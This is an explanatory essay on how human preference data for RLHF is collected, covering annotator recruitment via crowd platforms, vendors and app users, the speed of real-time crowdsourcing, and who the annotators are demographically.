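# Who the Anonymous Crowd Is and Whose Preferences End Up in Trained AI

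## How a stranger's choice becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to give answers that people prefer. A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. Developers have no formula for a helpful answer, so they show people a request with two answers and ask them to pick the better one. The developers collect many thousands of these choices and adjust the model to fit them. The people who choose are annotators, a word that covers anyone who labels, rates or compares material for training or testing a model. The developers never meet most of them. Some are crowd workers, who do short paid online tasks for clients who usually do not know their identity. Others work for contracting firms, and some are chatbot users who were shown two replies and asked which they liked better.

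In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook on the method, Lambert gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of handwritten example answers, which is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

### From a prompt to an updated model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why their garden tomatoes keep splitting. The model writes two answers. Answer A gives uneven watering as the cause, in three plain sentences. Answer B lists six possible causes under headings. An annotator reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make up a preference pair.

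The pair may hold less information than the annotator gave. Many task screens ask how much better one answer is, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Early work at Anthropic used eight points, which left no midpoint for a tie. Lambert explains that developers then usually reduce the rating to A or B before training, so an annotator who barely preferred A and one who thought B was useless leave the same record. The choice is also relative, so A would still enter the data as the winner even if both tomato answers were wrong.

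The answers being compared normally come from the model in training or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own writing style and comparisons of another model's answers are less useful for training. Preference data therefore becomes less useful as the model changes, so developers tend to collect it in rounds, using a newer version of the model each time. Lambert counts 14 stages of collection for Meta's Llama 2.

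The next step is a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people would choose. In its classic form it takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model currently gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that A wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

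Training compares this prediction with the annotator's choice. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), which applies the method to automated vehicles, gives the standard penalty. For a single pair, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. The same formula makes the adjustment to each score proportional to 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a choice that contradicts the reward model's prediction changes the scores almost three times as much as one that confirms it. The formula includes no information about the annotator, so the adjustment is the same whether they had a good reason or clicked the wrong button.

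The reward model then stands in for the annotators. The chatbot writes several answers to each prompt in a new batch, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on a small open model from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes reinforcement learning with 128 prompts per step and 16 answers to each, or 2,048 answers to score before each update. Human raters could not keep up with that volume, and no person reads most of the answers. By this stage the tomato choice has become a very slight tendency towards short, plain answers, which can affect replies that have nothing to do with gardening.

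Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. This simplifies the engineering, but *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that DPO still needs human-annotated pairs.

### Where the choices come from

The oldest large source is the open task market, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk is the best-known example. A client, called a requester, lists a batch of small jobs with a price for each and decides whether to accept the finished work. Workers browse the list and take the jobs they like. The requester can limit a batch to workers in one country or to those with a good record of accepted work, but within those limits the jobs go to whoever takes them first.

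People who join an opt-in panel such as Prolific answer questions about themselves, including their age, country and first language. A requester describes the participants it wants, and the platform offers the task to members who fit. This gives the requester some idea of who is responding, though it relies largely on members' own answers, and the panel includes only people who chose to join.

The large AI laboratories mostly buy data from managed vendors, companies that recruit, train and check annotators for them. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are among the biggest. In a typical purchase, as Lambert describes it, the buyer and vendor agree on a long instruction document full of corner cases, and the vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches because the first weeks are for calibration. A contract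 of around $500,000 is considered small.

Vendors have changed how they find people as the work has shifted toward skilled professionals. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) portrays them as labour middlemen who supply programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists to companies such as OpenAI and Meta. 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026; roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows Katya, a content marketer who had lost work to automation. A LinkedIn advertisement from an unfamiliar firm led Katya to Mercor's site, where an AI interviewer named Melvin asked about the details of Katya's CV. The job offer came weeks later, along with a contract, a background check and monitoring software. Managers put Katya in a chat channel with several hundred others and referred to the buyer only as "the client". Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through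 its platform each week.

Older outsourcing firms do similar work on a similar scale. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, Casilli quotes the newspaper's finding that thousands of people rate the output of Google's AI products through GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. Buyers can screen annotators for judgment as well as skill. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers.

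People can also be recruited inside mobile apps, where someone who opened the app for another purpose is shown a short question, often with a small reward for answering.

The last source, a product's own users, costs almost nothing. They supply choices when ChatGPT shows them two replies side by side, or when they tap a thumbs-up. On Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures and learn from the one the user selects. Companies use some of these choices only to compare versions of a model, not for training. But even a user who has opted out of training may hand over an entire conversation by rating a reply in it, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

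### Project Lily

These sources can overlap in a single project. In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media published leaked documents and an insider's account of an OpenAI programme known internally as Project Lily. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and assess the chatbot's replies, so the project combines users' prompts with hired reviewers' judgments.

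A reviewer opens a dashboard, selects a task and sees a real prompt, sometimes with a conversation attached. The reviewer reads the prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of replies from ChatGPT. According to the instruction guide, replies should show an understanding of the user's intent, help accurately and read as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show reviewers steering the chatbot away from sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and from talking about itself as if it were human.

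Reviewers do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's past requests, which can include where in the world the user lives. OpenAI filters conversations to remove personal information and acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

In the second stage, the reviewer did not ask the question and will not use the answer. The project therefore records one stranger's guess at what another stranger wanted, judged by a company's written standard. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also compare the answers, since people tend to reward replies that flatter them. One argument for using a separate reviewer is that they have no stake in being flattered by an answer to someone else's question. But the reviewer also cannot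 tell whether the advice worked, and has to infer from a few lines of text whether the user wanted comfort, a quick fix or a full explanation.

Human review of chats extends beyond Project Lily. Anthropic uses it for users who switch the setting on, and Google's Gemini carries a notice that people review some saved chats, according to The Next Web's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI also has larger projects than Lily. A follow-up by Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, cites an internal document that puts more than ten thousand contractors on some projects. Vendors have dismissed several of these contractors for using AI to do the training work.

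### How much human comparison still matters

In 2026 human comparison is one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and programming, a developer can often have software check the answer against a known solution or run the code, without an annotator. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how rubrics extend this idea to open-ended tasks: someone breaks the quality of an answer into explicit criteria, an AI judge marks each one, and the marks add up to a score. The result depends heavily on how good the judge is. In a third approach, called AI feedback, a model compares the two answers using a set of written principles.

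Laboratories' papers differ on how far these methods can replace people. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, goes furthest. Its developers dropped the classic reward model that returns a single number. Instead, the model in training judges answers itself using rubrics, and the same reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. The paper reports that this takes "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". *GLM-5* (2026), on another Chinese model, describes a mixture of fixed rules and two kinds of learned reward model. Its developers also gave people a different role, writing expert answers that serve as examples of style, so that the model does not learn only from machine-written text.

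NVIDIA's papers show most clearly how human choices still feed into training. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* is generative, meaning that it writes an assessment before it scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes how such a judge reads the conversation and two candidate answers, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. The judge's own training data include HelpSteer3, a set of human-labelled comparisons, along with a portion of the votes that visitors cast on Arena and some synthetic safety data. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the judge's reward during training depends on how its ranking and scores compare with the recorded ones, many of which come from people. Someone who voted on Arena out of curiosity may therefore have helped to shape a model made by a company they had no dealings with.

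NVIDIA is still collecting preference data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, published in October 2026, describes an "alignment teacher" trained mainly by RLHF on a mix that includes newly collected preferences. The developers reduced the number of comparisons the judge model makes. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the judge compared every pair of answers to a prompt, which would mean 120 comparisons for 16 answers. For the new teacher, it compares each answer with one fixed reply from another company's model, which would mean 16 comparisons.

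All these papers describe models whose developers publish the weights. There is less evidence about the leading closed models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers, and OpenAI's hiring shows large demand for human judgment, but Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. A falling share of human data would not make each annotator less influential. If a small set of human labels calibrates a judge, and the judge then scores every answer in training, each label has more influence than it did when developers bought labels in bulk.

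The paid work is also shifting. Many of the people in the feature on 凤凰网 now write rubrics, grade other workers' rubrics, or write the ideal reply that a judge will compare the others to, instead of spending their days choosing between two answers. A tomato expert doing this work would write down that a good answer names uneven watering first, rather than vote for answer A. An AI judge would then apply that rule to every answer the model produced to that question.

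## How a crowd is recruited in seconds

A managed vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches, which suits a developer who can plan two months ahead, but other requesters want an answer while they wait. Around 2010, computer scientists working with Mechanical Turk found that they could cut the delay from minutes to seconds by recruiting people before there was work for them. This led to the instant crowd, a group of people recruited within seconds or minutes to give short judgments on demand. At least one company now sells instant crowds to AI developers, who can use the crowd's choices while a model is still training.

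### Keeping workers busy until a question arrives

VizWiz was an iPhone app for blind people. The user photographed something, asked a question about it aloud, such as "Which can is the corn?", and heard answers from several Mechanical Turk workers. *VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010) describes quikTurKit, the software that found those workers quickly.

Most workers looked for jobs on the platform's search page, where they could sort the listings by date, price or title. quikTurKit posted up to 64 times as many copies of the job as it needed, adding up to four every ten seconds, so that some copies stayed near the top of the newest listings. It used two titles and three prices, from one to three cents, to fill more of the first page. The surplus was necessary because workers took only a fraction of the copies within the first few minutes.

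The app also alerted the server as soon as the user began taking a picture, so recruiting could start early. The user then needed 78 seconds on average to finish the photo, record the question and send it. The requester paid workers who arrived during that time to answer old questions, mainly to keep them at the screen. Each job contained three questions, and the website always served the one with the fewest answers, so a new question went to the next worker who became free.

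Eleven blind users tried the app for a week and asked 82 questions, at about seven cents each. First answers took 133 seconds on average, and 71 were correct, counting accurate explanations of why a photo was unusable. In a one-day follow-up with three users, the researchers kept about eight workers engaged at all times, which cost $4.67 an hour, and correct answers arrived after 27 seconds on average.

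### Paying people to wait

A retainer pool pays workers a small amount to stand by, instead of giving them the old questions. In *Crowds in Two Seconds*, Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues (2011) had workers accept a job, read the instructions and leave a browser tab open while they did something else. When a task arrived, a dialog box appeared and a chime sounded. Workers usually earned half a cent to one cent a minute for waiting, or 30 to 60 cents an hour.

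Their first experiment tested how long workers would stay ready for a task, which was to click on every verb in a paragraph. Workers agreed to wait for up to 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 30 minutes, for payments that rose from 2 to 32 cents, and the alert came at a random moment within that period. Over six days, 280 workers completed 1,545 tasks. When the maximum wait was five minutes or less, 46% to 61% of workers responded within two seconds of the alert, and 69% to 84% within three. Only 66% ever responded in the ten-minute condition, and 49% in the thirty-minute one.

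The second experiment tried to speed up workers' responses after a ten-minute wait. The researchers randomly assigned workers to a plain button with no alert, the usual alert, the alert plus a game of Tetris, or the alert plus a three-cent bonus for responding within two seconds. With the bonus, 61% responded within two seconds, compared with 25% with the alert alone. Workers offered the bonus also completed more than twice as many tasks.

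To estimate how many people to keep on standby, a requester can divide the number needed by the share who respond in time. With the alert alone, half the workers in the second experiment responded within three seconds, so a requester who wanted five people that fast would need ten in the pool. The bonus raised the share to 74%, so the requester would need only about seven.

Bernstein and colleagues built several applications on the pool, and A|B was the closest to preference data. A user took two photographs, perhaps wearing a different sweater in each, and asked which looked better. In tests with eight workers waiting, A|B returned five votes in five to seven seconds. An annotator who chooses between two chatbot answers does much the same job. The reported speed doesn't show whether another five people would have voted the same way.

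Another application, Adrenaline, shows the risk of acting on the first votes to arrive. Workers looked for the best frame in a ten-second video by moving a slider along the timeline. Once a third of them had stayed within the same quarter of the timeline for two seconds, the software restricted everyone to that quarter and repeated the process. The median result took 11.6 seconds. The people who had shot the videos rated the chosen frames 5.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 6.6 for a slower method in which one group proposed frames and another voted on them. The ratings varied too widely for much confidence in that gap, but the researchers saw that a common cause of bad photos was the software declaring agreement before workers had had time to look around. They also warned that low-quality workers could steer the search if they responded first.

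### How many people have to wait

A pool can run out of workers when several tasks arrive close together. In *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing*, Bernstein, Karger and colleagues (2012) calculated how often this happens, using a formula from telephone engineering for how often callers find every line busy.

Suppose that each task takes one worker out of a pool with c places, and that the system immediately starts looking for a replacement. Let ρ (rho) be the average number of tasks that arrive in the time it takes to replace one worker. Erlang's loss formula gives the probability π(c) that a new task finds all c places empty:

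π(c) = (ρ^c / c!) / (1 + ρ + ρ²/2! + … + ρ^c/c!)

On Mechanical Turk, a new worker arrived about every six seconds. If a task comes every twelve seconds on average, ρ is 6/12 = 0.5. With a pool of two workers, the fraction is (0.5²/2) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) = 0.125/1.625, so no worker is waiting for 7.7% of tasks. Adding a third worker makes the top 0.5³/6 = 0.0208 and the bottom 1.6458, which lowers the share to 1.3%.

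The requester pays standby wages only to workers who are waiting. Their average number is c − ρ(1 − π(c)), so at a standby wage of s per minute the pool costs s(c − ρ(1 − π(c))) per minute. The table uses a standby wage of half a cent a minute and 300 tasks an hour, and excludes pay for the tasks themselves.

| Places in the pool | Tasks that find nobody waiting | Missed tasks per hour | Standby pay per hour |
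|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 100 | 20¢ |
| 2 | 7.7% | 23 | 46¢ |
| 3 | 1.3% | 4 | 75¢ |

The third place costs 29 cents an hour and prevents delays for about 19 tasks. Real pools do somewhat worse, because requests tend to come in bursts, whereas the calculation assumes they arrive independently, and because 10–20% of waiting workers never respond to the alert. Bernstein and colleagues suggest alerting a second worker if the first does not respond promptly.

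Requesters miss far fewer tasks when they share a pool. Two requesters who each have two places and ρ = 0.5 miss 7.7% of their tasks. If they merge their pools, they have four places and ρ = 1, and the same formula gives a miss rate of 1.5%. A platform that serves many clients can therefore promise speed with proportionally fewer people standing by.

### Calling people back before there is a task

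Even a full pool takes a second or two to react. To shorten this delay, Bernstein and colleagues proposed "precruitment" in the 2012 paper, in which the platform predicts when the next task will come and sounds the alert slightly early. They tested this with a game of Whack-a-Mole. Workers waited for a minute, answered the alert and then looked at a "Loading..." screen for up to 20 seconds before a mole appeared. Fifty workers played 373 rounds. The median worker began moving the mouse half a second after the mole appeared, compared with 1.36 seconds when the alert and the mole came together. Workers who had watched the loading screen for 20 seconds reacted about as fast as those who had just arrived. The researchers acknowledge that a game probably holds attention better than most paid tasks.

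These experiments lasted hours or days. *A 10-Month-Long Deployment Study of On-Demand Recruiting for Low-Latency Crowdsourcing* (Huang and Bigham, 2017) followed a retainer pool for ten months and 745 conversations. The pool supplied workers for Chorus, a chat assistant whose replies came from crowd workers. After the first two months, more than 80% of waiting workers responded within 20 seconds. But keeping five people on standby around the clock would have cost about $2,000 a month, so the researchers recruited a few more people than each conversation needed and kept the extra workers waiting for the next one. Half of the conversations still began with no workers waiting. In a survey of 101 of the workers, the main complaint was low pay for waiting, and 79% said they usually did other paid tasks while they waited.

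### Votes in place of advertisements

Rapidata, whose founder started it out of frustration with slow data labelling, does not need to pay workers to stand by. Millions of people are already waiting for advertisements to finish in mobile apps, and Rapidata offers some of them a short task instead.

Public information about the scale of this recruitment comes mostly from the company. VentureBeat, drawing on a press release and an interview with the founder, Jason Corkill, reports that the company reaches 15 to 20 million people through apps such as Duolingo and Candy Crush. Corkill says 50–60% of people choose the task over a video advertisement. The company claims it can collect 1.5 million annotations an hour. It tracks each respondent's reliability over time through an anonymised ID and says it does not collect respondents' identities.

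Corkill also says that a few clients request votes from inside the training process. Rapidata's *Online RLHF* describes the steps. The model in training produces candidates for one prompt, usually between 4 and 16. The platform shows them to people two at a time and turns the votes into a ranking, using the Bradley–Terry formula or Elo, a related rating system from chess. The developer's code then uses the ranking for the next update, either through a reward model or directly through DPO. Rapidata says the whole cycle takes about three to eight seconds, with hundreds of cycles running in parallel.

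Those numbers are hard to reconcile. The page's sample display shows 6,320 annotations a minute and 323 rankings in progress. At that rate, about 105 votes a second, each ranking would receive two or three votes in eight seconds, far fewer than the 28 possible pairs among eight candidates. A ranking could collect hundreds of votes in that time only if most of the crowd were working on it. Rapidata's *Continuous human feedback for RLHF* gives a slower example, in which each batch has up to five minutes to collect 600 responses. If time runs out first, the developer receives the votes that have arrived, marked as incomplete. Developers can also "preheat" the system about five minutes before they need fast answers.

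Even the slower version could be fast enough to use live votes in some steps of RLHF, at least for pictures that people can compare at a glance. At 50 votes a prompt, the minimum in Rapidata's sample code, one 128-prompt training step of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano would need 6,400 votes. That would take about a minute at the rate Rapidata advertises for this service, just over 6,000 annotations a minute. Live voting is harder to imagine for two long answers about a tenancy dispute, although the company offers text comparisons too. Replacing the reward model with live votes would also make each step's ranking depend on whoever was available at the time, whereas a reward model learns from choices that people made over weeks or months.

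### Are the votes any good?

In the largest published collection, Rapidata staff members Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024, *Finding the Subjective Truth*) gathered more than two million votes on four image generators within a few days, from 144,292 people in 145 countries. A session contained up to three comparisons and lasted about 12.5 seconds. Anyone who answered faster than a minimum time had to wait five seconds as a penalty, and some tasks were checks with an obvious right answer. The paper describes these safeguards but gives no error rate.

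*Rapidata vs. Prolific* (Teikari, 2026), a company test from August 2026, put the same 300 questions to crowds on Rapidata and Prolific. Each question showed a line of text and two images, one of which matched the text. Rapidata collected 15,000 answers from 5,103 people in about two minutes, and 91.6% were correct. Prolific's 150 participants took just over an hour to give 3,000 answers, of which 98.0% were correct. A thousand answers cost $4 on Rapidata and $76 on Prolific. Rapidata's respondents receive no money, which Teikari presents as a reason for them not to cheat.

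An 8.4% error rate on a two-way choice is consistent with about one answer in six being a random tap and the rest being correct. Taking the majority of nine answers per question gave the correct result 99.9% of the time, but every question had a correct answer that a careful look would reveal. When people choose the nicer of two pictures, there is no correct answer to check against, so a requester can't tell a random tap from a real preference.

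There is little outside evidence on how reliable Rapidata's votes are. *Correction Training for Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on image generation, used Rapidata to compare methods, with 800 votes on each measure. In one setting, two methods produced identical images, so any difference between their scores came from asking people again. This comparison gives a sense of how noisy such votes can be, though it tests the repeatability of a total and not of any one person's choice. *FIRM-Video* (2026) took about 3,000 pairs of prompts and videos from a preference set that Rapidata had published, and used them in a dataset for training reward models. This shows that Rapidata's data is used by people other than its customers, but it doesn't verify the votes.

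The closest test of the underlying idea that was independent of Rapidata is *GameLabel-10K* (Zhou, 2024). Zhou worked with the developer of a mobile strategy game, Armchair Commander, to offer players image comparisons in place of advertisements. Players earned in-game currency according to their accuracy on check items, in which one of the two images came from a different prompt. Over three weeks, 188 players took part, and their average accuracy on the check items was 74%, where guessing would give 50%. Because the system removed players who did badly, the average label came from someone with 83% accuracy. Zhou suspects that many players did not read the prompt in detail. This was one game with a small crowd, and Rapidata's controls may well work better, but the result is well below 91.6%.

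### Who is there when the request arrives

A request that expires in seconds can reach only people who are online, free at that moment and willing to answer. If Corkill's figures are right, 40–50% of those who see Rapidata's offer prefer the advertisement. Nobody has published a comparison of these people with those who accept the offer. The mix of nationalities among online workers also shifts over the day. People who frequently open their apps reach more advertisement breaks, so they probably have more chances to vote. In Zhou's game, 16 of the 188 players supplied nearly half the labels. Huang and Bigham likewise found that a fairly small group of regulars took most of their jobs, and a third of the workers they surveyed used browser extensions to track the jobs.

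A large sample does not remove this kind of selection. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen's own figures show that their benchmark has too many respondents from Africa, too few from North America and too many young people, although they call it "truly representative".

A platform can strengthen the selection by rewarding speed. In their 2012 paper, Bernstein and colleagues proposed giving each worker two reputation scores, one for median reaction time and one for the share of alerts answered. Someone who missed an alert would lose the job and the pay. This makes sense for a camera app, but in preference data it would give more of the votes to people with quick reactions and few interruptions. A short time limit has the same effect because it cuts off the slowest answers.

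Recruiting this quickly also leaves little time to find out who is answering. Prolific verifies members' identities when they join, long before they answer a given question. An anonymised ID can show that the same account passed earlier checks, but it cannot confirm the age or gender its owner typed in.

Cross-checking also suffers when few workers have arrived. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) describes the first month of Chorus, when a reply normally needed the support of 40% of the workers present. To keep response times reasonable, the system dropped that rule when only one or two workers had arrived. One user who asked how to back up a database received a link to a television comedy clip. Such cases were rare, but they show how much power the first workers to arrive can have in a small live pool, including anyone who deliberately tries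 to take control of it.

Asking the same person again is even harder. In Teikari's test, the median Rapidata respondent gave three answers. To check whether that person would make the same choice the next day, a requester would have to wait for them to reach another advertisement break.

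## Who the workers are

Platforms that recruit people in seconds know little about who they are. Slower platforms and managed vendors know more but publish little of it. Amazon releases no figures on how the Mechanical Turk workforce changes. Anthropic reported the age, race, gender and education of its 2022 annotators, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025) points out that the company's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 describe only in general terms what workers from outside firms do.

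Academic papers also often omit details about their annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported on annotators' recruitment for 90% of the tasks, but on their language proficiency for only 24% and their training for 19%. Papers that used annotators to evaluate models gave less detail than papers that used them to build datasets. The true reporting rates may be lower, because the search favoured papers whose titles or abstracts mention annotation.

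Outsiders usually study these workers by posting a questionnaire on a platform as a paid task. This reaches people who browse for tasks but misses most of those who work for vendors. Vendors' staff are also harder to interview. Miceli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* that confidentiality agreements were uncommon among the platform workers they surveyed but ubiquitous in outsourcing firms. The best evidence therefore comes from the open platforms, although the large AI laboratories mostly buy from vendors.

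### A survey every 15 minutes

*Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) reports the most thorough historical measurement of these workers. From March 2015 to July 2017, the researchers posted a new copy of a short survey every 15 minutes. Each copy was open to one worker and paid five cents, and nobody could answer more than once in 30 days. They collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 people.

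About 75% of the workers lived in the United States, 16% in India and 1.1% in Canada, which came third. Women made up 51% of all workers and 55% of those in the United States, but men outnumbered women in most other countries. The workers were younger than working-age American adults overall, with 60% born after 1980 compared with 40%. Workers in the United States had a median household income of about $47,000, compared with $57,000 nationally, and were half as likely as Americans overall to live in households earning over $100,000.

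The mix of countries changed a great deal over the day. At midnight UTC, which is early evening in New York, about 90% of respondents were American. At 10 a.m. UTC, around dawn in New York and mid-afternoon in India, about 45% were. A requester who ran the same comparison at both times, with no country filter, could get different results just because the respondents came from a different mix of countries.

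Amazon's rules also affected which countries workers came from. The American share fell sharply around May 2016, while the shares from Canada, Britain and elsewhere rose. Difallah and colleagues believe this happened because Amazon had lifted a 2012 restriction on enrolling workers from abroad. The international share then drifted back towards its earlier level.

### Counting a crowd

In 2017 Amazon advertised access to more than 500,000 workers, while academics had earlier estimated that about 7,300 were available for research. Difallah and colleagues tried to find out which figure was closer by using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals.

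An ecologist traps n₁ animals, marks them and lets them go. Later the ecologist traps n₂ animals and finds that m of them have marks. If the marked animals have mixed back in with the rest, their share of the second catch, m/n₂, should be about the same as their share of the whole population, n₁/N. Rearranging gives the size of the population:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

On Mechanical Turk, workers counted as "captured" when they took the survey. In April 2015, 2,812 workers took it. In June, 2,828 did, including 593 who had also taken it in April. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of 2,812 × 2,828 / 593, or about 13,400 workers.

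This calculation assumes that nobody leaves between the two catches and that everyone is equally likely to take part. Departures raise the estimate, because workers who have left cannot appear in the second catch. Differences in activity lower it, and on a platform where a few people do most of the work, that error is much larger.

Suppose that a platform has 10,000 workers. Each month, 1,000 regulars each have a 50% chance of taking the survey, and 9,000 occasional workers each have a 5% chance. On average, 500 regulars and 450 occasional workers take it each month, for a total of 950. About 250 regulars and 22 or 23 occasional workers take it in both months, so m, the number of people in both surveys, averages 272.5. The estimate is 950 × 950 / 272.5, or about 3,300, a third of the true number. It is too low because regulars are more likely to take both surveys, which makes the overlap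 as large as it would be in a much smaller crowd.

In general, the simple formula gives the true number of workers divided by 1 + Var(a)/E(a)², where a is a worker's chance of taking part, and E(a) and Var(a) are the average and variance of a. In the example, the average is 0.095 and the variance is about 0.018, so the formula gives about a third of the true 10,000. If every worker had the same chance, the variance would be zero and the estimate would be correct.

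To correct for this, Difallah and colleagues counted how often each worker appeared over the 28 months and fitted a distribution of activity levels to the counts. In the fitted model, 78% of workers never took the survey, so the 39,461 people they saw were the other 22%. That implies a total of about 178,800 workers over the whole period. This estimate depends on the shape of the distribution they chose. A method that does not assume that shape gave a minimum of 97,579.

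Difallah and colleagues also multiplied the total by the average chance of taking part, and concluded that about 2,450 workers were available at any moment. This figure is less reliable than the others because the survey had room for 96 people a day, or 2,880 in 30 days, and workers filled nearly all of those places in April and June 2015. It may reflect how often the researchers posted the survey more than how many workers were online.

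Worldwide counts have the same problem. Miceli and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate of between 154 million and 435 million online workers, including freelancers. The range is wide partly because the higher figure includes people who have done such work only occasionally.

### Regulars, newcomers and people who leave

In the example, regulars are 10% of the workers but 53% of each month's respondents, even though the survey allows only one response a month. Most annotation jobs let one person do many tasks, which can increase the regulars' share further. A dataset may therefore contain the choices of far fewer people than the platform's size suggests.

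Workers who take part often can also differ from the rest. Difallah and colleagues found no link between how often people took part and their gender or income, and only a small one with age, but Indian workers took part more often than others. After adjusting for this, they estimated India's true share of the workforce at 10–14%.

Quick recruitment seems to favour heavy users. When Miceli and colleagues ran a survey on Prolific, each batch of places filled within a couple of hours, and they concluded that they had probably recruited too many heavy users. Their earlier surveys in France and Spain stayed open for weeks, and after an initial burst of responses they slowly reached occasional workers as well. A requester who wants occasional workers has to offer more places than heavy users can fill and then wait.

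The pool of workers also changes over time. Difallah and colleagues estimated that half of Mechanical Turk's workers left within 404 days. At that rate, 2^(−t/404) of them remain after t days, which is 53% after a year and 29% after two. New arrivals kept the platform about the same size. If a developer repeated a comparison two years later and got a different result, the reason could be that opinions had changed or just that different people had answered.

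Switching platforms does not guarantee a new set of people either. In Miceli and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents had used other platforms besides Prolific, and these people had used 3.4 platforms on average. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of people who worked on several platforms, including Mechanical Turk, nearly two-thirds of them men. Difallah and colleagues had found an even split on Mechanical Turk alone. The multi-platform study did not aim for a representative sample, so the difference is only weak evidence that people who work across many platforms are a different group.

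### Two surveys of American annotators

Difallah and colleagues' data end five years before ChatGPT appeared. Two American surveys from 2025 cover people who train current models. A vendor paid for one, and a union and a campaign group ran the other.

The consultancy Oxford Economics surveyed US annotators on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, for Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025). It emailed a random selection of them in October 2025 and kept 914 responses after quality checks. Scale AI funded the work and advised on the questions. The report gives no response rate, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. For example, annotators who had stopped getting work had little reason to answer.

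Eighty-four percent of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the US workforce, and about four in ten had a master's degree or doctorate. Women made up 58%. About two-thirds were White, 14% Asian, 13% Black and 9% Hispanic or Latino. The median respondent was between 35 and 44 years old. Three in ten spent less than ten hours a week on annotation, and 9% spent 40 hours or more.

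The report emphasises that 94% of respondents had other professional or educational activities, but this figure includes full-time carers, retired people and freelancers looking for a job. Only 23% had a full-time job elsewhere, and another 12% had a part-time one.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025) draws on a survey of 160 US data workers, run between April and July 2025, and interviews with 15 of them. AWU-CWA is the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises people who work for Google's parent company, and TechEquity campaigns on technology and labour. The two groups recruited respondents through social media and workers' own networks. They told people in the invitation, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, that the results would inform policy and support organisations "working to build worker power", so people with complaints had more reason to take part.

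The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Some moderated content or rated search results rather than comparing chatbot answers. Women made up 52% of those who gave their gender, and 80% of those who gave their race were White. A third reported a disability. Several said in interviews that illness or caring duties kept them from working outside the home. The median respondent had been with their current employer for one year. This fits the high turnover that Difallah and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk, although the two figures measure different things.

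The two surveys suggest different levels of reliance on this work. In the union's sample, 45% had no other job. In Scale AI's sample, 94% had another main activity, but this could include study or childcare, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Recruitment methods probably explain some of the remaining difference. Both samples were mostly White and had more women than men. This agreement is more convincing than either survey alone because one sample came from a company's mailing list and the other from workers' networks.

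### Outside the United States

The European workers were much younger. Miceli and colleagues surveyed 577 Prolific members in nine countries in March and April 2024, with funding from The Left, a group in the European Parliament. About 13,000 of Prolific's roughly 150,000 eligible members at the time met the study's conditions on country and language. The median age of respondents was 27, 37% were students, and 41% were women. More than three-quarters had a higher-education qualification, compared with 38% of adults across much of the EU. One in five was born outside the country where they lived.

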